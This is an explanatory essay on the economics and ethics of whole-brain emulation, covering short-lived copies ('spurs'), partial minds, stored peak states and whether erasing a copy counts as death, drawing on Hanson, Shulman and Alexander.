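# Spurs, partial emulations and mind pruning in a whole-brain emulation economy

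## Brain emulation and an economy of copied workers

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Because it would be a file, anyone with the hardware could copy it, pause it or run it faster than a human brain. For about thirty years, a small group of researchers has studied what that would do to work, wages and minds. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written much of this research and calls the emulations "ems". Carl Shulman and Scott Alexander, among others, have asked where competition between such copies would lead. The stranger predictions involve copies that work for an hour and then end, copies stripped of whatever their job does not need, and copies merged back into one. It isn't obvious that all of these would be minds in the sense that a person is.

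### What an emulation is and what it needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

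Hanson often compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer can study the old program and rewrite it, or can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, then run the old program without understanding it. In a talk titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson listed three requirements for doing this with a brain. The first is cheap, fast, highly parallel computers. The second is a scan of a single brain, detailed enough to show each cell's type and which cells connect to which. The third is a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its own state and sends signals out. Combined, the scan and the cell models should produce an emulation that responds to the world as the scanned person would. It would also remember being that person, so someone would have to convince it that it was the emulation.

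### How far the work has come

Brain mapping has gone well in small animals but is much less advanced in mammals. In September 2026 an international consortium published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). By contrast, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In a piece of human cortex of about the same size, people had fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

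A wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how quickly each cell responds, so modellers have to estimate those values from recordings of living brains, which are still incomplete. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's individual neurons at the same time. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300.

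In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of the virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that simulated sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in a brain model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A handful of output neurons then steer a simulated body, whose movement changes the model's next sensory input. The brain model and the body synchronise every 15 milliseconds. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron moves the body, and controllers that were trained separately produce the walking.

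Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, replied with a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly body that Brunton's team had trained to walk under the control of a worm's connectome. Since a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, walking is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model was not a full copy, according to *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The Carboncopies Foundation proposed a stricter test in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as the living animal's, including when the animal is idle, and an upload should carry the memories of one individual.

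Researchers have simulated brains at human scale, but only as feasibility tests. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 test at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, thinks an accurate emulation of a brain the size of a fly's could arrive within three to eight years. A human one might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, though Schons allows it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Others are starting directly with the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on five years of data that scientists have yet to collect, and notes doubts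 about whether it will work or be useful.

The date is perhaps less important for an economy of copies than what the first emulations would be like. Schons expects them to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains, and a generic brain would lack any one person's training in law or engineering. Most current models also hold the strengths of their connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. If so, it could not do even an hour's work.

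### Why wages would fall towards the cost of hardware

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, worked out the economics of a world where brain emulation works through the case of an emulated contract lawyer. The lawyer doesn't mind whether copies of her exist, and somebody offers to pay for one. She might agree if the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can practise law immediately, with no childhood or law school to pay for, so her decision depends on whether a lawyer's fees, plus any starting money, would cover the copy's minimum needs. If the fees are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

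So she copies herself, her copies do the same, and each new lawyer lowers the fee a little. The copying stops when the fee reaches her minimum. Even if most emulations refuse to reason this way, the outcome is the same. A few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep fees up, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of whoever will accept the lowest fee.

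Hanson argues that selection among emulations would push wages down to near subsistence, a level that only just covers the hardware, energy and other costs of running an emulation. Few people today would agree to work for bare upkeep, but emulations who value life even when it is hard, and who accept low wages, would leave more copies than the others. Lenders would also have good reason to seek them out, as borrowers who will repay.

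In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) treats the cost of running an em as roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If running at *s* times human speed costs *k* × *s* dollars an hour, then one hour of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) costs *k* dollars at any speed. An employer can run a copy faster to finish sooner or slower to rent less hardware, but neither makes an hour of thought cheaper. Let *w* be what an hour of subjective work earns. While *w* is well above *k*, an extra copy is profitable, so somebody will make it. The extra labour lowers *w*, and copying slows only as *w* falls close to *k*.

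Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks exist. A tweak changes how an emulated brain is set, such as by weakening a desire or strengthening focus, without removing any part of it. Hanson presumably chose these numbers to ensure competition between workers. In 1994 he allowed that all the copies of one person might agree to limit their numbers and sell their labour above cost to recover what they had spent on training, much as a software firm does. Such an agreement is harder to maintain when copies of hundreds of other people, each in many variants, can bid for the same job.

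Ems earning such a wage need not be miserable, because comfort in virtual reality costs very little. Hanson expects them to live without hunger, pain or sickness, though they would work most of their waking hours. Factories could make workers as fast as machines, so total output would grow very quickly, and Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks. Humans who own capital would get rich, but those with only their labor to sell would be in serious trouble. Competition among ems would leave very little slack. If part of a brain used a fifth of the hardware and added nothing to the job, a family that managed without it could underbid its rivals by up to a fifth.

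Strong global coordination to restrict copying would stop the fall in wages; Hanson grants this but thinks it would require surveillance on a scale that is hard to manage. The link between cost and speed is uncertain because it depends on future hardware. The 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation running in real time would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly because several petabytes of synapse data must stay in memory even when not in use. On such chips, running the emulation at a tenth of the speed would save much less than nine-tenths of the cost. The memo also estimates that one per cent of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 20 such emulations. At that price nobody would hire the lawyer's copies, so the scenario requires far cheaper hardware.

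### What Hanson assumed

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* came out in 2016, and a revised paperback in 2018 added four sections and 18 per cent more text. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, markets are competitive and governments regulate lightly. He then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out the rest of that society, from wages to religion. He presents the result as what would happen if nobody were in charge, not as something readers should want.

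The book's most far-reaching assumption is that emulations are black boxes. Owners can switch an emulation on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow, but they cannot add one person's musical skill to another person's memories. The book allows for a limited set of tweaks but no useful reorganisation, arguing that brains are too complex and too poorly understood. Other forecasters dispute this judgement.

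Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. Veteran researchers had told him that their fields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human level in 20 years. AI has since gone far beyond that, while nobody has yet emulated a fly. The analysis therefore reads as a conditional. Hanson framed it that way in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), as a description of the world we get if emulations are the first cheap human-level AI.

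The forecast also depends on which technology matures last. If computers do, people see the change coming and it spreads gradually, but if cell models do, it is abrupt and unexpected. Recent work points towards cell models maturing last, which under Hanson's scheme would make the change abrupt. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms, and the 2026 memo singles out the rules by which connections change over hours and days.

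### Copying, pruning and merging

A spur is a copy that an emulation makes for one short task, after which the copy ends or retires. The emulation that carries on is called the trunk. Spurs are possible even if emulations are black boxes that people can copy and erase but do not understand. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy.

Pruning and merging require more than copying an emulation, because someone has to understand and change its internal workings. Pruning removes brain parts or faculties that a job does not need, leaving a partial emulation. Merging combines separate copies, or what they have learned, into one mind. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the era of uploads would end once people understood the brain well enough to merge copies or split off "partials". His 2016 book places both within the era but gives them a minor role. It has a section on partial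 minds, but Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity entirely and more likely to have a weaker inclination towards art, sex or parenting. Merging appears among the variations on the main scenario.

Whether the products of these operations would be minds like ours depends on whether they would be conscious and whether they would be integrated. A being is conscious if it has experiences. A mind is integrated if its perception, memory, feeling and planning work together as one subject. Something could have one of these properties without the other. For example, a fragment of visual cortex running alone might, for all anyone knows, have some slight experience without being an integrated mind.

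Much of the literature on emulation avoids the question of consciousness. Zanichelli and colleagues leave it out of their survey, and Hanson's talk sets it aside to focus on the economics. Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, discusses both consciousness and whether uploading preserves personal identity, and finds it as unclear as ever whether anyone ought to pursue the technology. Hanson argued in 1994 that a complete emulation would behave as the original person did, including like someone with feelings, and that plenty of people would take that behaviour at face value. This is a prediction about what people will believe, and it depends on the emulation being complete. A pruned emulation only has to do its job, whether or not it acts like the original, and its ability to draft contracts well is not much evidence that it is conscious.

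## Copying a mind for one short task

Suppose the contract lawyer from Hanson's 1994 essay is now an emulation, and a client sends her a thousand agreements to check. At an hour each and ten hours a day, she would need a little over three months. Instead, she could sleep, read the client's instructions and have an operator make a thousand copies of her, each of which checks one agreement and then ends. The copies are called spurs, and the lawyer who carries on is their trunk.

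### From trunk to spur and back

Every spur starts in the state the trunk was in at the moment of copying. If a lawyer is tired when she is copied a thousand times, all thousand spurs start tired, so she rests first. Then she reads everything the copies will need, such as the client's aims and the terms it refuses to accept, and every copy remembers reading it. Divided among a thousand copies, a two-hour briefing takes about seven seconds of running time per copy. Longer training works the same way. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that the wage for a job would include the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies.

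She also has to agree to the plan before she is copied. Afterwards all the versions have the same memories, and each learns which one it is only from what it sees next, perhaps agreement number 412 on a desk. The copies should at least begin with her intentions. As Hanson explained to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, new experiences do change an emulation's character, but slowly. An hour of work should therefore change the copies little.

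Next the operator pauses the trunk and saves her state. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, estimates that this state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. Loading four petabytes onto new hardware within a minute means moving about 67 terabytes a second. The memo's central estimate spreads one emulation over 20,000 chips, so each chip would have to receive only about 3 gigabytes a second, a rate data centres already handle.

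Storing a saved state costs little compared with running a mind. An emulation needs roughly the same memory however fast it runs (Grace 2015, *Time flies when robots rule the earth*), and a stored state needs no computing at all. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes.

The operator then starts each copy on its own hardware, at whatever speed suits the job. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, a spur that lasts one subjective hour finishes in 3.6 seconds. The operator collects the marked-up agreement and either erases the copy or retires it to run slowly and very cheaply. Hanson's ems think of erasure as forgetting rather than dying. The trunk receives a thousand documents but doesn't remember writing any of them. If a spur noticed something odd about clause nine, she will know only if it left a note.

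### What the rest was costing

A spur is cheaper than an ordinary worker because nobody has to pay to run it outside working hours. If running an emulation for one subjective hour costs one unit, an emulation that lives continuously and works *h* hours out of every 24 costs 24/*h* units per hour worked, or 2 units on a twelve-hour day and 3 on an eight-hour day.

An employer can't cheaply avoid the cost of rest for an emulation that keeps working. Pausing the emulation saves most of the money, but a paused brain does not recover, so it has to be run through its sleep. Running the rest period faster doesn't save money either, because an hour of subjective time costs the same at any speed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*, suggests speeding a worker up a thousandfold for a week's holiday, so that it returns in about ten minutes. This shortens the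 wait, but the employer still pays for a full week of subjective time.

Spurs lower the cost of labor because many of them can share the cost of one trunk's rest. If the trunk rests for *R* hours and then *N* spurs work *H* hours each, the cost per hour worked is 1 + *R*/(*N* × *H*), where one unit is the cost of running an em for an hour. A trunk that rests for 24 hours and produces a thousand spurs working ten hours each gives 1 + 24/10,000, or about 1.002 units. That cuts the cost by a factor of almost exactly two compared with a twelve-hour worker and three compared with an eight-hour one. This is evidently the source of Hanson's saving of "a factor of two or three". He told io9 that a copy that works eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per working hour as one that then rests for sixteen, and that a saving that large would make most workers short-lived. He guesses that ems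 would work twelve hours a day, which would put the saving at the lower end of his range.

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a version in which the trunk also works. A plumber starts the day by splitting into a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour job. All but one of the copies end when the job is done, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a leisurely life of two hours' work a day. Across all the copies, however, 2,000 of the 2,022 hours run each day are spent on plumbing, at a cost of 1.011 units per hour worked.

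Spurs save running time only if the trunk produces enough of them, though two can be enough. If a trunk rests for 24 hours and produces a single ten-hour spur, each hour of work takes 3.4 hours of running time, compared with 2.4 for the same person working ten hours a day in the ordinary way. With two spurs the figure drops to 2.2, and with more it falls quickly towards 1.

Sleep also changes the 2026 memo's price comparison. The memo compares $40,000 for an hour of real-time running with about $200 for an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time. This treats every hour of running as an hour of work, which is nearly true of spurs. An emulation that runs 24 hours a day but works only eight of them would cost $120,000 for each hour worked.

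### Why many tasks would last an hour

Hanson gives figures for mental fatigue, which Alexander quotes. Mental performance drops by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. A worker therefore needs one minute of rest for every ten minutes of work to stay level, so breaks take up one eleventh of the shift, or about 9 per cent. Hanson rounds this to a tenth of the workday and says that people need a break every hour or two. He concludes that employers would design many em tasks to take about an hour, so that a spur could start fresh, finish the task and end before it needed a break.

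On the same figures, a spur that works for sixty minutes ends at 94 per cent of its rested performance and averages 97 per cent. A continuing worker who takes six minutes off after each hour also averages 97 per cent while working, but over the whole 66 minutes does only 88 per cent of the work that a permanently fresh mind would do.

| Arrangement | Units per hour on shift | Units per hour of fully rested work |
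|---|---|---|
| Continuing worker, eight-hour day, with breaks | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Continuing worker, twelve-hour day, with breaks | 2.00 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 ten-hour spurs from one trunk, with breaks | 1.002 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 one-hour spurs from one trunk, no breaks | 1.002 | 1.03 |

Most of the gain comes from avoiding sleep and leisure. Shortening spurs from ten hours to one saves about another 9 per cent, which still matters in an economy where rivals compete on small margins.

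Replacing spurs every five minutes instead of every hour would use more hardware time on settling in, because each new copy has to get its bearings, and that time also has to be paid for. If a spur takes *s* minutes to settle in and then works for *T* minutes, it produces *T* − 0.0005*T*² minutes' worth of fully rested work and uses *T* + *s* minutes of hardware. Work per minute of hardware is highest when *T* = √(*s*² + 2000*s*) − *s*. The best length is 61 minutes with two minutes of settling in, and a little over two hours with ten. In the two-minute case, a spur of half an hour or of two hours does less than 2 per cent worse. The size of the task would therefore probably matter more than fatigue in deciding how long a particular spur lasts. Hanson told MIT IDE that spurs would last "only a few hours".

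These numbers suggest that much longer shifts would be a mistake. Alexander imagines a trunk that is always on holiday and sends out a thousand copies every morning to work for 24 hours, so that 99.9 per cent of the company's emulations are at work at any moment. If fatigue built up at a steady 0.1 per cent a minute, those copies would be useless within 17 hours. A linear estimate is unreliable over that many hours, but the company would still do better to replace the copies at midday.

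### Keeping the best hour and reusing it

In Hanson's scheme, the trunk continues from day to day, and each spur inherits whatever state the trunk is in when it is copied. Six years before Hanson's book, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a more selective method. The operator regularly saves an emulation's state, then identifies and keeps the most productive one. For each short task, the operator copies that state, runs the copy on the task and then immediately deletes it, which frees the hardware for another copy of the same state. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take under an hour or so. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of copies, and Shulman expects it to suit groups of emulations that accept this for the sake of shared aims.

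Alexander gives the simple example of a surgeon who does five operations a day and needs to carry nothing over from one day to the next. The hospital saves the surgeon's mind after one good night's sleep and starts a copy at the beginning of the working day. When the copy begins to tire, it finishes its current operation and the hospital deletes it. Another copy of the same rested surgeon does the next operation, so the surgeon never has to sleep again.

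Reusing an old state would save the lawyer with her thousand agreements almost no rest, because her one night is already shared among so many spurs. The surgeon would save a great deal. Ten hours of operating take 24 units if one surgeon lives continuously, 34 if a trunk rests every day while a relay of copies does the work, and 10 if every copy is made from one state stored after a night's rest. A stored state is therefore most useful for skills that the economy needs in small amounts.

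For everyone else, the attraction has to be quality. The "severalfold" claim can be compared with the figures in the table, where an hour-long spur beats a continuing worker by a factor of 2.2 on a twelve-hour day and 3.3 on an eight-hour day, even without selecting peak states. To reach a factor of five, the peak hour would have to be worth about 2.3 ordinary rested hours in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Shulman says the gap between peak and average could be very large and cites research on long medical shifts and on rest breaks in computer work, but doesn't quantify it. The best argument for Shulman's view may be that spurs don't get bored by repetition, because each stored copy starts the task with the same patience no matter how many copies have done it before.

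Finding the peak state is harder than saving it, because a state saved every five minutes over a twelve-hour day yields 144 candidates, and the one that preceded the best hour's work may just have preceded an easy problem. The operator can run, say, a hundred copies from each state for an hour each on a range of test tasks and compare the averages. These trials would take 14,400 hours, adding less than 1.5 per cent to the cost of a million hours of later work.

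Some jobs can't fit into an hour because the worker has to learn a lot before doing anything useful. Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot after the worker has learned it. Suppose the lawyer has to draft a forty-part contract from a file that takes three hours to read. She reads it, sleeps for eight hours and has the operator save her state. Forty copies then each draft one part in an hour. The 40 hours of drafting take 51 hours of running time in total, compared with 160 if each copy had to read the file first.

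When work is divided this way, the pieces must still be fitted together. In the 2012 talk, Hanson sketched a software developer who designs the main modules of a large program and the interfaces between them, then splits into one copy per module. Each copy designs its submodules and splits again. As testing finishes at each level, only one copy is kept to test the larger piece, until a single developer is left who in some sense wrote the whole program but remembers writing only a small part of it. The method depends on good interfaces and would go badly wrong if the modules needed redesigning halfway through.

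A stored state also goes out of date. A copy wakes up believing that it is still the day of the snapshot, and someone has to tell it about every change in the law since then. Eventually the briefing takes so long that it makes more sense to take a new snapshot. Stored states might still suit early emulations rather well. According to the 2026 memo, a brain changes the strengths of its connections over minutes to hours and grows or removes connections over days to weeks, and researchers understand the slower changes less well. An hour-long spur would need the faster changes to remember how a conversation began, but it could probably manage without the slower ones. It would not matter if the model became confused after two weeks, provided nobody ran it for more than an hour.

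### When the lost learning costs more than the rest

A deleted spur takes with it whatever it learned on the job. Hanson names this as the price of the method, and it can be set against the saving. Let *r* be the rest that a continuing worker needs for each hour worked, which is one hour on a twelve-hour day and two on an eight-hour day. Let *v* be the lasting value of what the copy learns in an hour's work, in the same units. The employer should keep the copy if *v* is greater than *r* and end it otherwise. (Knowledge that can go into a written note doesn't count towards *v*, since the note survives anyway.)

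The size of *v* depends heavily on how much work will draw on the lesson. If an hour of practice makes all later work 0.01 per cent more productive, and the copy and its descendants go on to do 10,000 hours of work, the lesson is worth one hour of work. That barely offsets the rest time needed on a twelve-hour day. But a trunk with a thousand ten-hour spurs produces 10,000 hours of work in a single day. A popular trunk should therefore spend time learning almost anything that makes its copies even slightly better.

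The employer need not keep all thousand copies. Unless someone finds a way to merge minds, whatever each copy learned stays in that copy, and tomorrow's spurs can be made from only one of them. Keeping a second copy therefore usually adds very little to the large value of keeping the first. Hanson's plumber example is consistent with this, since one copy out of a thousand goes home each day. If the employer can choose which, it should keep the one that learned the most on the job.

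Routine jobs suit spurs. Plumbing calls and checks on standard contracts teach an expert little that is new, and queuing at the motor vehicle office, one of Hanson's examples, teaches nothing. Research and running a long project suit spurs less well. What a scientist understands on Friday depends on a week of failed attempts that would not all go into a note. For surgery, it depends on the operation. Alexander's surgeon suits routine operations, but a hospital trying out a new procedure would want somebody to remember the first fifty.

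Dealing with people is also awkward, because a client who spends an hour with a lawyer's spur remembers a conversation that no surviving lawyer remembers. In the 2012 talk, Hanson proposes copying whole teams, including friends and lovers, and ending or retiring them together so that nobody is left without their friends. In the book, he expects spurs to deal more with one another, and the standard view of a virtual office would leave them out unless someone asked to see them.

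An economy of spurs could also do much of its learning in training, where there are few pupils and every later copy inherits what they learn. Shulman suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, testing them all, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Hanson similarly says that ems would want productivity to vary a lot among trainees but little among workers. An employer can discard a trainee who turns out badly, while copies of an excellent one may do a million jobs.

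Hanson thinks minds become less flexible as they adapt to particular work, so even a successful em has to retire after about a subjective century. Routine work done by a spur does not age the trunk, which can save its remaining flexibility for things worth learning.

### Jobs where forgetting is useful

In some jobs, the employer would pay for the worker to forget. A client could ask a counsellor's spur for advice about an affair, and the original counsellor would know nothing about it if they met later. An auditor's spur could read all of a company's accounts, including trade secrets, and send out only an opinion. Hanson also imagines police spurs that search private information and report only violations of the law. An innocent person would lose less privacy to such a search than to an ordinary one. But the police might then search many more people, and whoever writes the list of reportable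 violations would have a lot of power.

These arrangements protect private information only if the output doesn't reveal it. A ten-page audit report can reveal many secrets, whether or not the auditor intends it to. Hanson's strictest design, which he calls a "safe", releases only one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

*Bits Of Secrets*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes how copies could be used to persuade someone without revealing a secret to them. Suppose you want an associate to stay away from a party because one of their exes will be there, but you don't want them to learn that the ex is in town and on good terms with the host. An operator copies both of you into a sealed box, where your copy explains the reason to your associate's copy, which decides whether it is good enough. The operator then erases the box, and the two originals hear only "yes" or "no".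 Your associate doesn't have to trust you, because the verdict comes from a copy that shares their judgement and has heard the evidence.

Hanson lists several other ways information can leak out. The offer to use a box is a clue that there is something to hide, and so is a conversation that ends early or an unusual request for records. If the box uses an ordinary cache, which keeps recently used data close at hand, an outsider could later check which records load faster than usual and guess what the copies looked at. Hanson therefore recommends a fixed running time, a wide, standard set of sources that the copies can consult unobserved, and no answer beyond the one bit. Even so, the bits add up over repeated use. Ten boxes on related questions give ten bits, enough in principle to pick out one possibility from 1,024.

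Your copy might also use the privacy of the box to threaten the associate, saying that you have arranged to hurt them unless the answer is yes. To guard against this, Hanson would add an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the box return "void". With three possible results, the box can let out at most about 1.6 bits instead of one, which seems acceptable.

An hour in the box with a judge costs three units. To reduce the cost, Hanson suggests letting people bet on what a box would return and running only a small percentage of the boxes. If operators ran one in fifty, the average cost would fall to 0.06 units plus the cost of the market. But traders who don't know the secret would have little evidence except the claimant's record, so the bets may work better for people who make many such claims than for someone making their first.

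Hanson's other examples include showing colleagues that a compromise is politically sound without saying who supports it, and letting investigators search your storage for stolen goods. A ruler could use safes to reassure citizens who suspect a plot. Hanson also notes that safes would make self-deception easier, because people could avoid knowing an awkward fact and still act on it when it mattered.

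All of this assumes that the operator erases the box. An operator who kept a copy would have both the secret and two stolen minds, and ems in Hanson's world fear mind theft more than most things.

The copies inside the safe must also be complete minds. The associate's copy has to weigh the evidence as the associate would, which may depend on an old grudge or a sense of when you are exaggerating. Spurs in more ordinary jobs are also complete, even when the work doesn't require it, because operators who don't understand how a mind works can copy it but cannot leave parts of it out. The lawyer who spends her only hour checking agreement 412 still has her childhood memories and her taste in music, and her employer pays to run her whole brain for that hour.

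## Ending, retiring or resetting the copy

When the lawyer's spur finishes agreement 412, its operator can erase it, store it, run it very slowly in retirement or let it continue as another lawyer. People disagree about whether erasing it kills somebody, and the disagreement matters more because the alternatives cost money.

### What each choice costs

A spur costs nothing to erase and little to store. At four petabytes each, the lawyer's thousand spurs would fill 4,000 petabytes, though an archive that recorded only how each spur differed from the trunk would presumably be far smaller. The client might pay for the storage, because Hanson thinks archived copies could help courts establish what an em knew or intended, and a dispute over agreement 412 might depend on that evidence. But stored copies could be stolen, and Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates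 might end up with millions of copies tortured into slave labour.

A retired copy keeps running at whatever speed it can afford, while a stored copy does not run unless somebody restarts it. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines an em with $10 in savings in a world where a year at human speed costs $100. At a thousandth of human speed, a year costs ten cents. The em's savings earn that much at 1 per cent interest, so it can run indefinitely, experiencing about a week every twenty years.

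Savings could grow much faster than that in an economy that doubles every few weeks. If they double every month and hardware prices hold steady, running an emulation forever at *s* times human speed takes savings of about 1,050 × *s* units, where one unit again pays for one subjective hour.

| What happens after the task | Savings needed, in units | Time the copy experiences per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
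| Erased | 0 | None |
| Retired at a millionth of human speed | 0.001 | 32 seconds |
| Retired at a thousandth of human speed | 1.05 | 8.8 hours |
| Retired at human speed | 1,050 | One year |

Retiring every one-hour spur at a thousandth of human speed would therefore roughly double the cost of its work. That would cancel the saving over a worker on a twelve-hour day, which was the reason for using spurs. At a millionth of human speed the cost would be trivial, but the spur would experience very little retirement. Real costs would be higher at either speed, because an emulation needs about the same memory however slowly it runs.

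Slow retirees also depend on a fast society staying peaceful. Hanson guesses that the whole em era might last one or two calendar years. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience that as 9 to 18 hours. Ems working at a thousand times human speed would experience a year of politics in about half a minute of the retiree's time. Alexander suspects that somebody would bomb the data centre within a couple of minutes of the retiree's time.

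If the spur carries on as a lawyer, it has to sleep, so the savings from avoiding rest are lost, and it has to find work at a wage close to the cost of running it. Its relatives also take on some risk, which would be much greater with a thousand new lawyers a day. In 1994 Hanson suggested that the law might hold all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does, and that families could insure themselves against this.

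### One survivor with everyone's savings

Alexander describes another way to pay for retirement. Thousands of copies of one em pool their savings. When they reach retirement, one copy chosen at random lives on the pooled savings, and the others end.

On Alexander's own figures, a thousand copies with $10 each have $10,000, which earns $100 a year. That is exactly enough for one em to live at human speed. Without the pot, each of the thousand could have lived at a thousandth of human speed, so the total amount of life is the same. Over ten calendar years the lone survivor lives for ten years, whereas a thousand separate retirees live for 3.65 days each. (The pot does save on memory, since only one mind has to stay loaded.)

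The pot gives all of this time to one copy, who then has long enough to learn a language or see how her friends' lives turn out. An em who regards every copy as herself might well prefer that to a thousand copies getting 3.65 days each. An em who cares only about the copy she happens to be faces a 99.9 per cent chance of ending that day. Her expected time is still 3.65 days, the same as without the pot, so even she might take the bet if she didn't mind the risk.

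She might also change her mind after losing. The scheme works only if the losers still want to go through with it, or if they made a binding agreement beforehand and somebody enforces it. The same conditions apply when an operator wants to end a spur that has finished its hour.

### The forgotten evening

Hanson's best-known defence of ending spurs compares it to forgetting a party after drinking too much. In 1994 Hanson applied the comparison to an emulation deciding whether to make a copy that might earn a great deal but would more likely fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse because they think of that as death. Others would think it not much worse than forgetting a party, since "they" would lose only what had happened since the copying. Hanson later wrote a blog post on the comparison, *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, and it has become the standard argument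 for spurs, whose ending is certain from the start.

If the lawyer, still in her biological body, drinks too much at a party and forgets her last hour there, nobody thinks that a person has died. If she is instead an emulation, and an operator resets her brain to its exact state an hour earlier, she loses the same hour, only more thoroughly. The operator could get the same result by erasing her and starting a copy saved an hour earlier, because a perfect reset and a restart from a backup are equivalent for software. Shulman says that people who care about psychological similarity might find this no worse than waking up after a night of carousing with no memory of it.

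The last step is to start the saved copy before erasing the other one, so that both run for a while, as happens with a spur. If restarting the backup one second after the erasure is harmless, it is hard to see how restarting it one second before could make the erasure murder.

So anyone who accepts the reset has little reason to object to the spur. The argument's weak point is the earlier step from the drunken evening to the reset. The same brain wakes up the day after the party and may still be affected by what happened, whereas after a reset nothing from that hour affects anyone's mind. Somebody who thinks that ending a spur is killing can say that a perfect reset is killing too, and that it only looks harmless because the victim is so quickly replaced.

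### What amnesia shows

Losing memories is common. In research that the British Psychological Society reported, 61 per cent of the students surveyed had had a total or partial blackout while drunk. But blackout drinkers wanted to fill in the gap, often by asking friends who had also been drunk, and some formed false memories as a result. A trunk might be just as curious about what its thousand copies did.

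A patient given certain sedatives for minor surgery can be awake, answer questions and complain of pain, yet remember none of it that evening. Few people would conclude that the patient felt nothing. Likewise, the trunk's lack of memory is no evidence that a spur felt nothing during its hour, and it doesn't make a miserable hour less miserable. An employer could not excuse cruelty to a spur by pointing out that nobody will remember it.

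The most famous clinical case is H.M., who could not form new memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy. According to the science fiction magazine Lightspeed, he could hold information for a few moments, perhaps minutes if nothing distracted him. His life was in one respect like a series of spurs, since each conversation started from roughly the same store of old memories. Yet he was plainly a person, with likes and dislikes, and doctors who hurt him would have wronged him.

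Human amnesia is also rarely total. Klein and Nichols (2012) set out the common view that long-term memory contains at least two systems, a declarative one for things a person can consciously recall and a procedural one for skills such as riding a bicycle. H.M. got better with practice at tracing a shape in a mirror, although he did not remember having tried it before. Erasing a spur removes its skills along with its memories, so the lawyer's trunk won't be even slightly quicker at reading contracts.

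Large-scale forgetting need not destroy a person either. *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that a finite brain has limited memory, so anyone who lived forever would eventually forget almost everything. They could still keep their personality and a few core memories, and it seems natural to say that they had survived. This supports Hanson's claim that losing an hour of memory is a small loss to the person who forgets. But the immortal, H.M. and the drunken student all go on living after they forget, whereas a spur ends and someone else has to continue in its place.

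### The future a spur doesn't get

At minute 59 the spur is a healthy lawyer who could live for decades. If death is bad mainly because of the life it prevents, the spur seems to lose nearly everything when it is ended. The drunk guest seems to lose almost nothing, because someone who forgets the party still gets the next day.

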